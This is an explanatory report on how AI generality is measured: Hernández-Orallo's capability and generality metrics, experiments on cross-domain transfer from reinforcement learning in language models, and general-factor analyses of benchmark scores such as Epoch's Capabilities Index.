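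- Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.
- The mean difficulty of the items the agent solved, H, is the average of h weighted by success: H = ∫ h ψ(h) dh / Ψ.
- Spread, S, is √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ)).
- Generality, Γ, is 1/S.

The expression for spread comes from the ideal case. If an agent solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it, the mean difficulty of the items it solves, H, is half of Ψ. Then 2H − Ψ is zero, and so is the spread. If the agent swaps some of its easy successes for hard ones, H rises and the spread grows. Multiplying 2H − Ψ by Ψ and taking the square root puts spread in the same units as difficulty.

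Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with items spaced evenly along it, and that three agents all have a capability of 5.

| Agent | H | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 and nothing above | 2.5 | √(5 × 0) = 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Solves half the items at every level | 5 | √(5 × 5) = 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Solves only the hardest half | 7.5 | √(5 × 10) ≈ 7.07 | About 0.14 | −1 |

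All three solve half the items, so an ordinary test score could not separate them.

The last column rescales generality so researchers can compare tests with different difficulty ranges. It is 1 for a perfect step, 0 for an agent that does equally well at every level, and −1 for the worst case. As printed, the formula takes the square root of a negative number for any agent with less spread than the middle case, so it works only if the root keeps the sign of the number inside it.

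Capability has to be reported as a second number alongside generality. An earlier paper on a related metric, *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), gives the example of one agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and another that is perfect only up to 2. Both have infinite generality, but the first can do more. When two agents are perfectly general, the more capable one can do everything the other can. General systems are also easier to predict, because when generality is perfect, success on a hard item guarantees success on every easier one.

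### What people, animals and programs scored

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated both numbers for a range of existing and new test results. The last column shows the correlation between capability and normalised generality. A value near 0 means the two have almost no linear relationship, and a value near 1 means they rise together.

| Test | Who took it | Mean normalised generality | Correlation |
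|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Letter series | The same people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | Humans, macaques and six neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises, difficulty by neighbours | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises, difficulty by tree depth | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |

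In the maze test, each person tried to find routes that collected as many dots as possible in 23 mazes. About 13% had negative normalised generality, which means they tended to fail on the easier mazes. The researchers suggest that some may have used a strategy that suits only certain mazes, such as staying near the middle. They also looked for a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind the scores, but none explained more than about 12% of the variation. Some individuals were nevertheless very general, which a statistic about the whole group could not have shown.

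The clearest specialists appear in the letter-series test, where people and programs had to continue a sequence of letters or fill in a gap. The difficulty of each item came from the length and running time of the shortest program that produces it. Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions. They were very capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of that type and failed simple series of other types. Among the people, those with higher capability tended to be more general.

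The 0.92 correlation between depth and generality in object recognition is weak evidence that the two are linked. Participants saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. The analysis has only eight data points, one for humans, one for macaques and one for each of the six networks, and the human one pools 1,472 people. The range of difficulties was also small. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the set-up alone might have produced the correlation.

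In 11 of the 13 analyses, which also include chess programs, video games and tests of apes, the correlation falls between −0.17 and 0.32. This is good evidence that the two numbers can vary separately, but weaker evidence about depth and breadth as this report defines them. A test made up entirely of mazes measures how far a person gets and how evenly they perform within a single domain. The video game results are more relevant because a system has to cope with dozens of different games. Their correlations were between −0.17 and 0.02, though all of the tasks were still games.

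### Who decides what is difficult?

The iris results depend heavily on how difficulty is measured. The programs had to assign 150 flowers to three species from the length and width of their sepals and petals. One measure counts a flower as difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belong to other species. The other counts how many branching questions a decision tree needs to classify it. For the same flowers and programs, the correlation was −0.32 under the first measure and 0.11 under the second. The most capable program was a neural network under the first measure and a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, under the second.

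Capability also depends on how the difficulties are spaced, even when the items stay in the same order. Hernández-Orallo (2018) notes in *I.G*, an earlier report on the same idea, that capability changes if one switches to a logarithmic scale, for example. In the worked example, relabelling every difficulty h as h²/10 keeps the scale from 0 to 10 and the items in the same order, but the old 5 becomes 2.5. The agent that solved everything up to the midpoint now has a capability of 2.5, and the one that solved only the hardest half has 7.5. Relabelling h as √(10h) instead gives them about 7.1 and 2.9. The two agents were tied on the original scale, but either can come out far ahead depending on the relabelling. A perfect step remains a perfect step under any such relabelling, but most values of generality between the extremes also change.

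Measuring difficulty is manageable within one domain if the domain has a natural unit, such as the number of odours a rat must remember. It is much harder across domains, because somebody has to decide which problem in contract law is as difficult as a given chess position. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues hope that a universal measure of difficulty might be possible. For the video games, however, they derived difficulty from the scores of other systems or a human reference, so their measure still depends partly on a population, which they had set out to avoid.

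The definition of spread also needs care. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should evaluate language models by generality instead of intelligence. They rightly point out that two models with the same average can have quite different curves. But they define spread as dispersion around the mean difficulty of the agent's successes:

S² = ∫ (h − H)² ψ(h) dh.

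With this formula, the agent that solves everything up to 5 and the agent that solves only the hardest half both have a spread of about 3.2, so they count as equally general. An agent that solves only items between 9 and 10 has a spread of about 0.29 and counts as more than ten times as general as either. Dhar and colleagues present their measure as following the 2021 one, but it gives a high generality score to agents that succeed only in a narrow band of difficulty, even at the top.

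### Evenness and the unseen domain

Generality in this sense describes how evenly an agent succeeds on the tasks in a test, up to some level of difficulty. Even with a perfect scale of difficulty, it would not measure generalisation across domains. Take the assistant from the first section, which its developers trained to do easy things in fifty fields. On a test of those fields, it solves the easy items and fails the rest. Its success rate falls steeply as difficulty increases, so its generality is very high. Its generality would be just as high if it were helpless in a fifty-first field, because the test contains no items from that field. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues draw a similar distinction between generality and generalisation, and acknowledge that their experiments cover only skills the agents had already acquired.

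The curve also doesn't show why an agent is uneven. An agent that fails a quarter of the items at every level might fail every item in a quarter of the domains, or it might be slightly unreliable in all of them. The 2018 report separated these cases by counting an item as solved only if the agent's expected success on it passed a threshold, such as 70%, but this requires testers to estimate how reliable the agent is on each item.

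Capability and generality are connected with learning in one indirect way. Hernández-Orallo considers a system that does not learn but stores a solution for every task. If difficulty is the length in bits of the simplest solution, and there are 2^h different solutions of difficulty h with nothing in common, storing all of them up to difficulty Ψ takes at least (Ψ − 1) × 2^(Ψ+1) + 2 bits. That is about 5 megabytes for a capability of 20 and about 14 petabytes for a capability of 50. At some point, learning solutions takes fewer resources than storing them, so a system that is both very capable and very general over an open-ended range of tasks has probably not memorised its answers. This reasoning does not apply to a published benchmark, because its tasks are finite and known.

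Measuring generalisation directly would require tasks that test learning itself. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of such a task should depend on how much exploration, demonstration or teaching the agent gets, and on which earlier skills it needs. They describe this as a research programme for years to come. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) instead tries to turn Chollet's generalisation difficulty into a calculable quantity. It assigns each test task a "domain distance" from the tasks in a system's training, and uses that distance when weighing the system's performance. The distance is zero if the test task was already in the training.

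A tester could also plot success against a distance of this kind instead of difficulty. The area under that curve would measure how far a system can move from what it was prepared for and remain competent. The result would depend on how the tester measures distance, just as capability depends on how difficulty is measured. The tester would also need to know what the system was trained on.

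## Does becoming expert in one field help a system in others?

Researchers rarely know everything a system learned from, but they can train it further in one domain and measure how that changes its performance in others. This effect is called transfer. If transfer is usually large and positive, a system that becomes expert in one field should also become more general. Otherwise, developers have to build depth and generality separately.

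### Why expertise can stay in one field

Some systems cannot transfer anything, because their designers built them for a single task. AlphaGo takes a position on a Go board and returns a move. AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts its three-dimensional shape. Neither can take a contract as input or comment on it, so more training in Go or biology would not help with legal work. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go with the same method, playing against itself, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

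Language models are different, because they can take in any subject that people write about. But their capacity and training time are limited, which Goldfeder and colleagues cited as a reason to specialise. Developers run into this problem. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) warns that training only on agent tasks, in which a model uses software over many steps, can make the model forget general knowledge, and that training on domains one after another erodes the earlier gains. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw" in which improving one skill makes others worse.

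Developers can avoid trading performance in one domain for performance in another by training a specialist for each domain and then combining them. In MiMo-V2-Flash, a student model attempts tasks in every domain, and the specialist for that domain scores each piece of text the student writes. The student's score on a test of repairing real software rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, close to the specialist's 74.2%. On a mathematics contest, it scored slightly higher than its specialist teacher, but its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar procedure with more than ten teachers.

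A model made this way can be both deep and broad, but its developers chose which domains had a teacher. This is close to the task-based route that Ngo described. The method also leaves fewer unfamiliar fields in which to test whether the model generalises.

The argument for transfer is that many fields share skills. A mathematician and a chemist both split problems into parts, check their results and abandon approaches that fail. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, cites research by Gandhi and colleagues in which models that already had habits like these improved more with further training. Another possible shared skill is predicting what an environment will do next. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba researchers trained models to predict how terminals, phones and other software would respond, and this improved the models' performance as agents on seven benchmarks.

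### How the experiments work

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the text in a huge collection. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but often answers in the wrong form, so they train it on examples of good answers to produce an instruction-tuned model. In the experiments on transfer, researchers then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

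Most of the experiments use a method called GRPO, which gives each attempt the score

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average (0.25), divided by the standard deviation (about 0.43), so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training pushes the model towards the successes and away from the failures. If all eight attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

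The researchers then test the model in other domains without training it on them. This measures what *Physical AI* calls direct transfer. It does not measure how quickly the model could learn those domains, which is also part of generalisation.

### From mathematics to medicine and law

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available models with the models their developers had started from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" reasoning (medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables). For models trained on mathematics, code or both, average accuracy rose by 11.08 percentage points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but fell by 0.27 on the knowledge tasks.

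Results varied widely around the averages because the models came from different developers who used different data. One coding model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 elsewhere. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same series gained about 25 points in its own domain and 24 elsewhere. Some scores are also implausibly low. A finance model scored 1.28% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe, and the model it came from scored only 3.26%. Guessing would score far higher, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise most of their answers.

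In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues also trained separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive reasoning. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points on mathematics but lost 1.81 points on the other two domains combined, because it improved at code but got worse at the knowledge tasks. The code copy also got worse at the knowledge tasks. The knowledge copy improved at mathematics but got worse in its own domain, which is hard to explain if training in a domain mainly teaches that domain.

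Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over when two domains need similar reasoning. Mathematics and code both have strict rules and definite steps, whereas legal and medical questions often require judgement about incomplete information. However, when they repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, its scores rose by 6.47 points on mathematics and 1.41 points in other domains. The second gain is small but statistically significant, so training in mathematics can sometimes help in other domains.

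### Which domains benefit from the others

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. They tested it on 500 mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, logic problems about who is lying, and puzzles of 36 types. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the first and last steps of training.

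| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Logic | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

Mathematics scores rose by at least 18 points whatever the model trained on. Logic and puzzle scores rose much less unless the model trained on the same kind of problem.

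The science scores are harder to interpret. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model started at around 10% and was still below 25% after training on mathematics or logic. A model that scores below chance is usually failing to give its answers in the expected format, and learning that format would raise its score without improving its knowledge of science.

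The order of training mattered too. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and then science, it scored 83.3% on mathematics and 40.8% on science. In the reverse order, it scored 77.8% and 25.4%. A single figure for transfer between two domains can therefore mislead, because training on the same two sets of problems can help or harm performance depending on which comes first.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar pattern in Qwen base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained on 3,000 problems from each of six domains and tracked 13 test tasks. Training in other domains improved results in mathematics, code and science, but logic, tables and simulation (working out what code will do without running it) mostly needed training data from their own domain.

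Both groups suspect that the models' pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and far less logic. This is plausible, but neither group measured the data, and difficulty may also play a part. Cheng and colleagues found that training on other domains readily improved scores on easy tests of mathematics and code but improved scores on hard ones much less, although pretraining presumably covered both subjects well.

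They also found a conflict between depth and transfer. When they trained the smaller model only on their harder mathematics problems instead of all of them, its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American contest, rose from 15.8% to 21.7%. But its score on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple programming, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Scores on harder tests outside mathematics changed less, and one improved.

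### Learning a subject or learning how to answer

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave the same training to a Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters and to its instruction-tuned version, using either 20,000 mathematics problems or 12,000 programming problems. Their puzzle tests were knights and knaves, in which some characters always lie, and zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out which features belong together. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three tests for mathematics and two for code.

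| Model | Mathematics | Code | Knights and knaves | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, before training | 22.5 | 67.5 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Base, after mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 26.4 | 18.4 |
| Base, after code | 19.2 | 73.9 | 13.9 | 31.2 |
| Instruction-tuned, before training | 35.6 | 72.9 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
| Instruction-tuned, after mathematics | 50.9 | 67.4 | 26.9 | 24.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, after code | 37.1 | 76.3 | 17.6 | 32.1 |

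Li and colleagues conclude that training a model on mathematics helps it with puzzles but hurts its coding. The harm was much worse with one of their two mathematics collections, CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After training only on CountDown, the base model's score on the HumanEval coding test fell from 70% to 24%.

It is less clear how much mathematics training helps with puzzles. Much of the base model's gain comes from zebra puzzles, on which it scored almost nothing before training. Code training raised its score on them to 31.2%, more than mathematics training did. But the instruction-tuned model scored 31.5% before any of this training and hardly changed after code training. The base model could probably solve many of these puzzles already, and training in either subject taught it to present its answers properly. Knights and knaves puzzles are better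 evidence of transfer, because mathematics training raised the instruction-tuned model's score on them from 10.1% to 26.9%.

Li and colleagues also show that these scores depend heavily on the text around a question. After training on knights and knaves puzzles, their instruction-tuned model solved 73.2% of 500 mathematics problems when tested with the same surrounding instructions as in training. With the Qwen family's standard instructions, it solved 1.8%. The model had clearly not forgotten mathematics, but a tester who used only the standard instructions would have reported severe negative transfer.

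Starting with a model that already answers properly avoids much of this problem. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) used an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Its GPQA score rose from 57.2% to 61.8% with mathematics training and to 62.2% with science training. Its score on the 2026 AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.4% with science training and to 58.4% with mathematics training. Neither kind of training improved coding by more than about one point. The gains in mathematics and science are much smaller than those in Yang and colleagues' table, but they are better evidence that the two fields help each other.

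### Why the results disagree

The widest positive transfer appears in experiments whose domains are close together. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built a library of programs that generate and check problems, and used it to train a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points. The largest loss was 2.3 points, on a set of abstract grid puzzles.

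Algebra and geometry share so many methods that they could count as one domain, and every problem in the library has a definite answer that a program can check. All of these tests are closer to the training than a legal question is to a mathematics problem. The gains also varied when Stojanovski and colleagues used outside tests. Training on the library's mathematics raised the Qwen model's score on MATH, an established benchmark, from 48.5% to 58.2%, but raised the score of a similarly sized Llama model only from 45.1% to 46.2%.

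The length of training may explain another disagreement. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 of the mathematics problems that Cheng and colleagues had collected. The models kept improving at mathematics, from school exercises to contest problems. They gained very little on code and science, and the larger ones got worse at zebra puzzles.

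Cheng and colleagues had found that training on problems from the same source helped more with code and science. But they used only 3,000 problems per domain, and they reported each model at the point in training where its average score over all the test tasks was highest. That choice favours finding transfer, because it leaves out any later stage at which the model improves in its own domain but declines in others. Hu and colleagues did see such a trend, in which the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics grew during training and then levelled off.

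Transfer depends on what the training rewards as well as on the domain. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on checkable answers with training on open-ended conversation, in which a second model judges the replies. Conversation training greatly improved conversation, reasoning and coding. Training on checkable answers improved reasoning, but its gains in conversation levelled off far below those from conversation training. Since most of the other experiments trained only on checkable answers, they may underestimate how well other kinds of training transfer.

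Training a model by imitation seems to damage its other abilities more than reinforcement learning does. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trained partly pretrained models on mathematics. Imitating worked solutions lowered their average score on six other benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it essentially unchanged. Imitation can also do harm within a subject. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to imitate disproofs of false theorems stopped recognising true ones until reinforcement learning restored the ability.

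The results also conflict over which domain benefits most. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested twelve pairs of domains and found improvements in nine, using statistical bounds on accuracy instead of raw scores. Mathematics training helped every other domain, but training on SQL, a language for querying databases, made mathematics worse. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, however, training in every other domain helped mathematics. A universal ranking of domains is therefore doubtful, though in most of the experiments distant or unfamiliar domains gained least.

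### Larger models

Most of these models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and all of them are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Larger models did not show wider transfer within the range that researchers tested. Cheng and colleagues found much the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Tan and colleagues found negligible transfer at sizes up to 72 billion. For larger models, the evidence comes mainly from developers' own reports, which seldom isolate one domain.

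*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compares versions of a 671-billion-parameter model trained on different tasks. An AI agent created 1,827 small environments with their own tools and tasks, such as planning a trip through China within a complicated budget. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone substantially improved the model on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments it had not seen in training. A version trained only on code and search did not improve on these benchmarks.

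Varied training therefore transferred where deeper training in two fields did not. But the tests, like the training, involved using software tools to complete a task, so the results show that the model could handle unfamiliar tools. They don't show that it could handle an unfamiliar domain. *Connect the Dots* (2026) similarly found that an agent with 8 billion parameters improved somewhat in types of environment that were not in its training.

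*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* claims that training a 309-billion-parameter model to repair software in about 120,000 environments also improved its mathematics, general reasoning and performance on other agent tasks. This is evidence that depth in coding can improve a large model's performance in other domains. However, the model had already trained on examples of reasoning, coding and agent tasks, so these domains were not new to it.

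### New skills or old ones drawn out

When reinforcement learning in one domain improves a model's performance in another, the model may not have learned anything new. According to the elicitation explanation, it acquired the skill in pretraining, and reinforcement learning only made it use that skill more reliably.

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a base model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If training then raises its success rate to 90%, an ordinary single-attempt test will show a large improvement on a problem the base model could already solve.

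Training can make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When the original model had 64 attempts at each, it solved all 29. Qu describes an influential study by Yue and colleagues (2025), which found that base models often catch up with their trained versions if both get enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues cite a finding that rewarding random or wrong answers can also improve mathematics scores, particularly in Qwen models.

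Elicitation would also explain why, in Yang and colleagues' table, logic training improved mathematics scores by 24.2 points, almost as much as the 25.7 points from mathematics training. A model could hardly have learned that much mathematics from logic puzzles about liars. More likely, it already knew the mathematics, and either kind of training taught it to reason at length and finish with a clear answer.

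Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can do more. Cheng and colleagues trained models on all six of their domains and found that on zebra puzzles the trained models outperformed their base models at every number of attempts tested. On the AIME, the smaller base model matched its trained version at 64 attempts, but the larger one did not. *KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger model, to search for information. With two attempts per question, the trained model scored higher than the original did with sixteen.

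Sixteen attempts is a low limit, though. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of solving it in sixteen attempts but a 92% chance in 256, so the original may have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally. A much higher limit can overstate ability on tests with short answers, because a model can eventually guess correctly. Pass@k is useful evidence, but it cannot clearly distinguish a skill that a model lacks from one that it rarely uses.

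Qu argues that both explanations can be right, depending on what the model can do before training. If it sometimes produces a full solution, training makes that solution more common. If it has mastered every step but never combines them, reinforcement learning may have nothing to reward, as when all eight attempts fail. In experiments on three small models, Qu found that some could perform every step reliably but still did not learn to combine them. After a modest number of worked examples of the combination, reinforcement learning produced large gains. If the model cannot perform the steps, it needs to learn those first.

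*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports the compatible result that a model learns a new action only after that action has succeeded in enough groups of attempts. For similar reasons, DeepSeek's developers kept only the training tasks that their model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

Even if reinforcement learning can create skills, these experiments provide little evidence of generalisation to domains that pretraining had not prepared the model for. A model that learned zebra puzzles by practising them gained depth. When mathematics improved without mathematics training, pretraining had probably prepared the model. The most informative cases are domains that were absent from the further training and probably scarce in pretraining. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, these were logic and puzzles, where scores rose by 2 to 13 points after training on the other domains.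 Some of that gain may be generalisation, but some may again come from learning how to present an answer.

*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the more promising approach of training a model to learn. The model worked on mathematical proofs and could look up what it needed in a textbook. On unfamiliar material outside mathematics, it then improved by 4.5 points at reasoning with new domain knowledge and by 1.2 points at applying new systems of rules. Models trained with a fixed selection of reading did worse than the original model on a test of online research. However, the ability to learn did not transfer to every kind of task. The researchers suggest that practice with proofs may be poor preparation for following a prescribed procedure exactly.

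## Are models that are strong in one field strong in all of them?

Transfer experiments follow one model through training, but researchers can also compare the published scores of many finished models. If the models that do best at mathematics also do best at law and coding, one underlying ability may explain all three results. Psychologists have studied whether people have such a general ability for more than a century, and AI researchers now use their methods.

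### How to calculate a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed a single hidden variable, *g*, for general intelligence. Researchers often look for such a variable using principal component analysis. Suppose four models take three tests and get these invented scores.

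| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 35 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 55 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 65 |

1. Put the tests on a common scale. Subtract each test's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that every column has a variance of 1 and the whole table has a variance of 3.
2. Find the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most, keeping the squares of the weights equal to 1 in total. Here the weights are 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 each for coding and law. This sum is the first principal component. Its variance is 2.47, which is 82% of the total.
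3. Find the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variance and is uncorrelated with the first. Here it is coding minus law, with 13% of the total. A third component takes up the last 4%.

All the weights in the first component are positive, so a model that scores well on it tends to do well on every test. Researchers call a component like this a general factor. A related method, factor analysis, tries to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each.

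A general factor describes a group of models, and an individual model may not fit the pattern. Model D has the highest general score, but C is better at coding. A general factor can't be calculated for one model alone, because there would be no differences to analyse, whereas the generality measure of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues can be calculated for a single agent. The method also ignores how high the scores are. If every model's law score dropped by 30 points, the components would be exactly the same, although the best model would now score only 35 in law. Every model can therefore be bad at the same thing even when there is a dominant general factor.

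A general factor does not have to come from a general ability. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer separates the statistical pattern from the claim that one mental capacity causes it. Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, suggested in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities. Two tests would then correlate because their samples overlap, and such correlations would produce a general factor.

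### One factor dominates

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. It accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with the 40% to 60% that Krakauer gives as typical for people. They interpreted the factor as "artificial general achievement". It resembled crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill), and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). If they are right, the factor mostly reflects how much a model has already learned, which is closer to breadth than to generalisation.

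Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (One passage in Epoch's notes swaps the last two figures, probably by mistake.) A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

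Later analyses also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard that includes tests of professional work. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covered a wider mix of benchmarks, including video and computer use.

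| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance on the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, counting each effort setting separately | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Up to 39 | About half |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because the methods and tests differ. The highest comes from five text-based tests and the lowest from the most varied collection, so a narrow choice of tests may explain some of the dominance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* similarly treats its 75% as a limitation of current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

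Epoch uses this pattern to combine 41 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but α is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

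The formula can be used to compare models that took different tests, but it assumes a single ability from the start. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, concede that one number cannot fully describe a model and say they chose it for simplicity. The method still works fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

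### What might inflate the factor

Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so scores on any two tests correlate if the models were released far apart in time. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, leading models released two years apart differ by 28 points. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a difficulty halfway between the two models' scores, the formula predicts about 5% for the older model and 95% for the newer one, a gap that ordinary specialisation could hardly reverse.

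Researchers can remove the time trend by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. When Krakauer did this, the first component fell from 90% to 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations between his five tests stayed positive. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the tests' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no fall. Release dates explain part of the pattern, but a strong factor remains. The correction may be too severe, because it also removes some of the real improvement in later models.

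Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor in a collection of open models is largely a stand-in for their number of parameters. This number is a known part of a model's design that improves nearly every score, and people have no equivalent. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tests from 0.64 to 0.48, a substantial drop that still leaves most of the correlation in place.

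The models are also not independent of each other. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, many of which were modified copies of a few base models. Counting copies as independent models makes results look more certain than they are and gives popular model families too much influence. Even so, the structure that best fitted their data had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. In Zhu's smaller collection, keeping only one version of each model made the first factor stronger, so duplicates had not created it.

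Missing scores are another difficulty. Krakauer's full table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks was only 42% complete, so his main result uses 19 models and five tests. Epoch filled the gaps in its component analysis with estimates from the five most similar cases. This method relies on models that are alike on some tests being alike on others, which could strengthen the pattern under investigation. Zhu used only models with a score on every test and still found one dominant factor, so filled-in data cannot be the whole explanation. But models with complete scores are mostly prominent ones, which may resemble each other more than the rest do.

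### Did reasoning models weaken the factor?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He divided models into four periods and calculated the first component separately for each, using four benchmarks that covered general knowledge, school mathematics, contest mathematics and coding. It explained 79% of the variance among three models released before March 2023, 92% among eight from the following year, 80% among seven from April to September 2024, and 64% among four released after that. The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that AI companies were all building models in the same way until early 2024 and then began to specialise.

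The 64% figure is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Krakauer checked his results by shuffling each test's scores among the models, which destroys any real connection between the tests. With eight models and four tests, the shuffled data gave a first component of at least 61% about one time in twenty. Chance produces even stronger patterns with four models, and he acknowledges that he could not run the check on that group. In every group where he could run it, the first factor passed and no second factor did.

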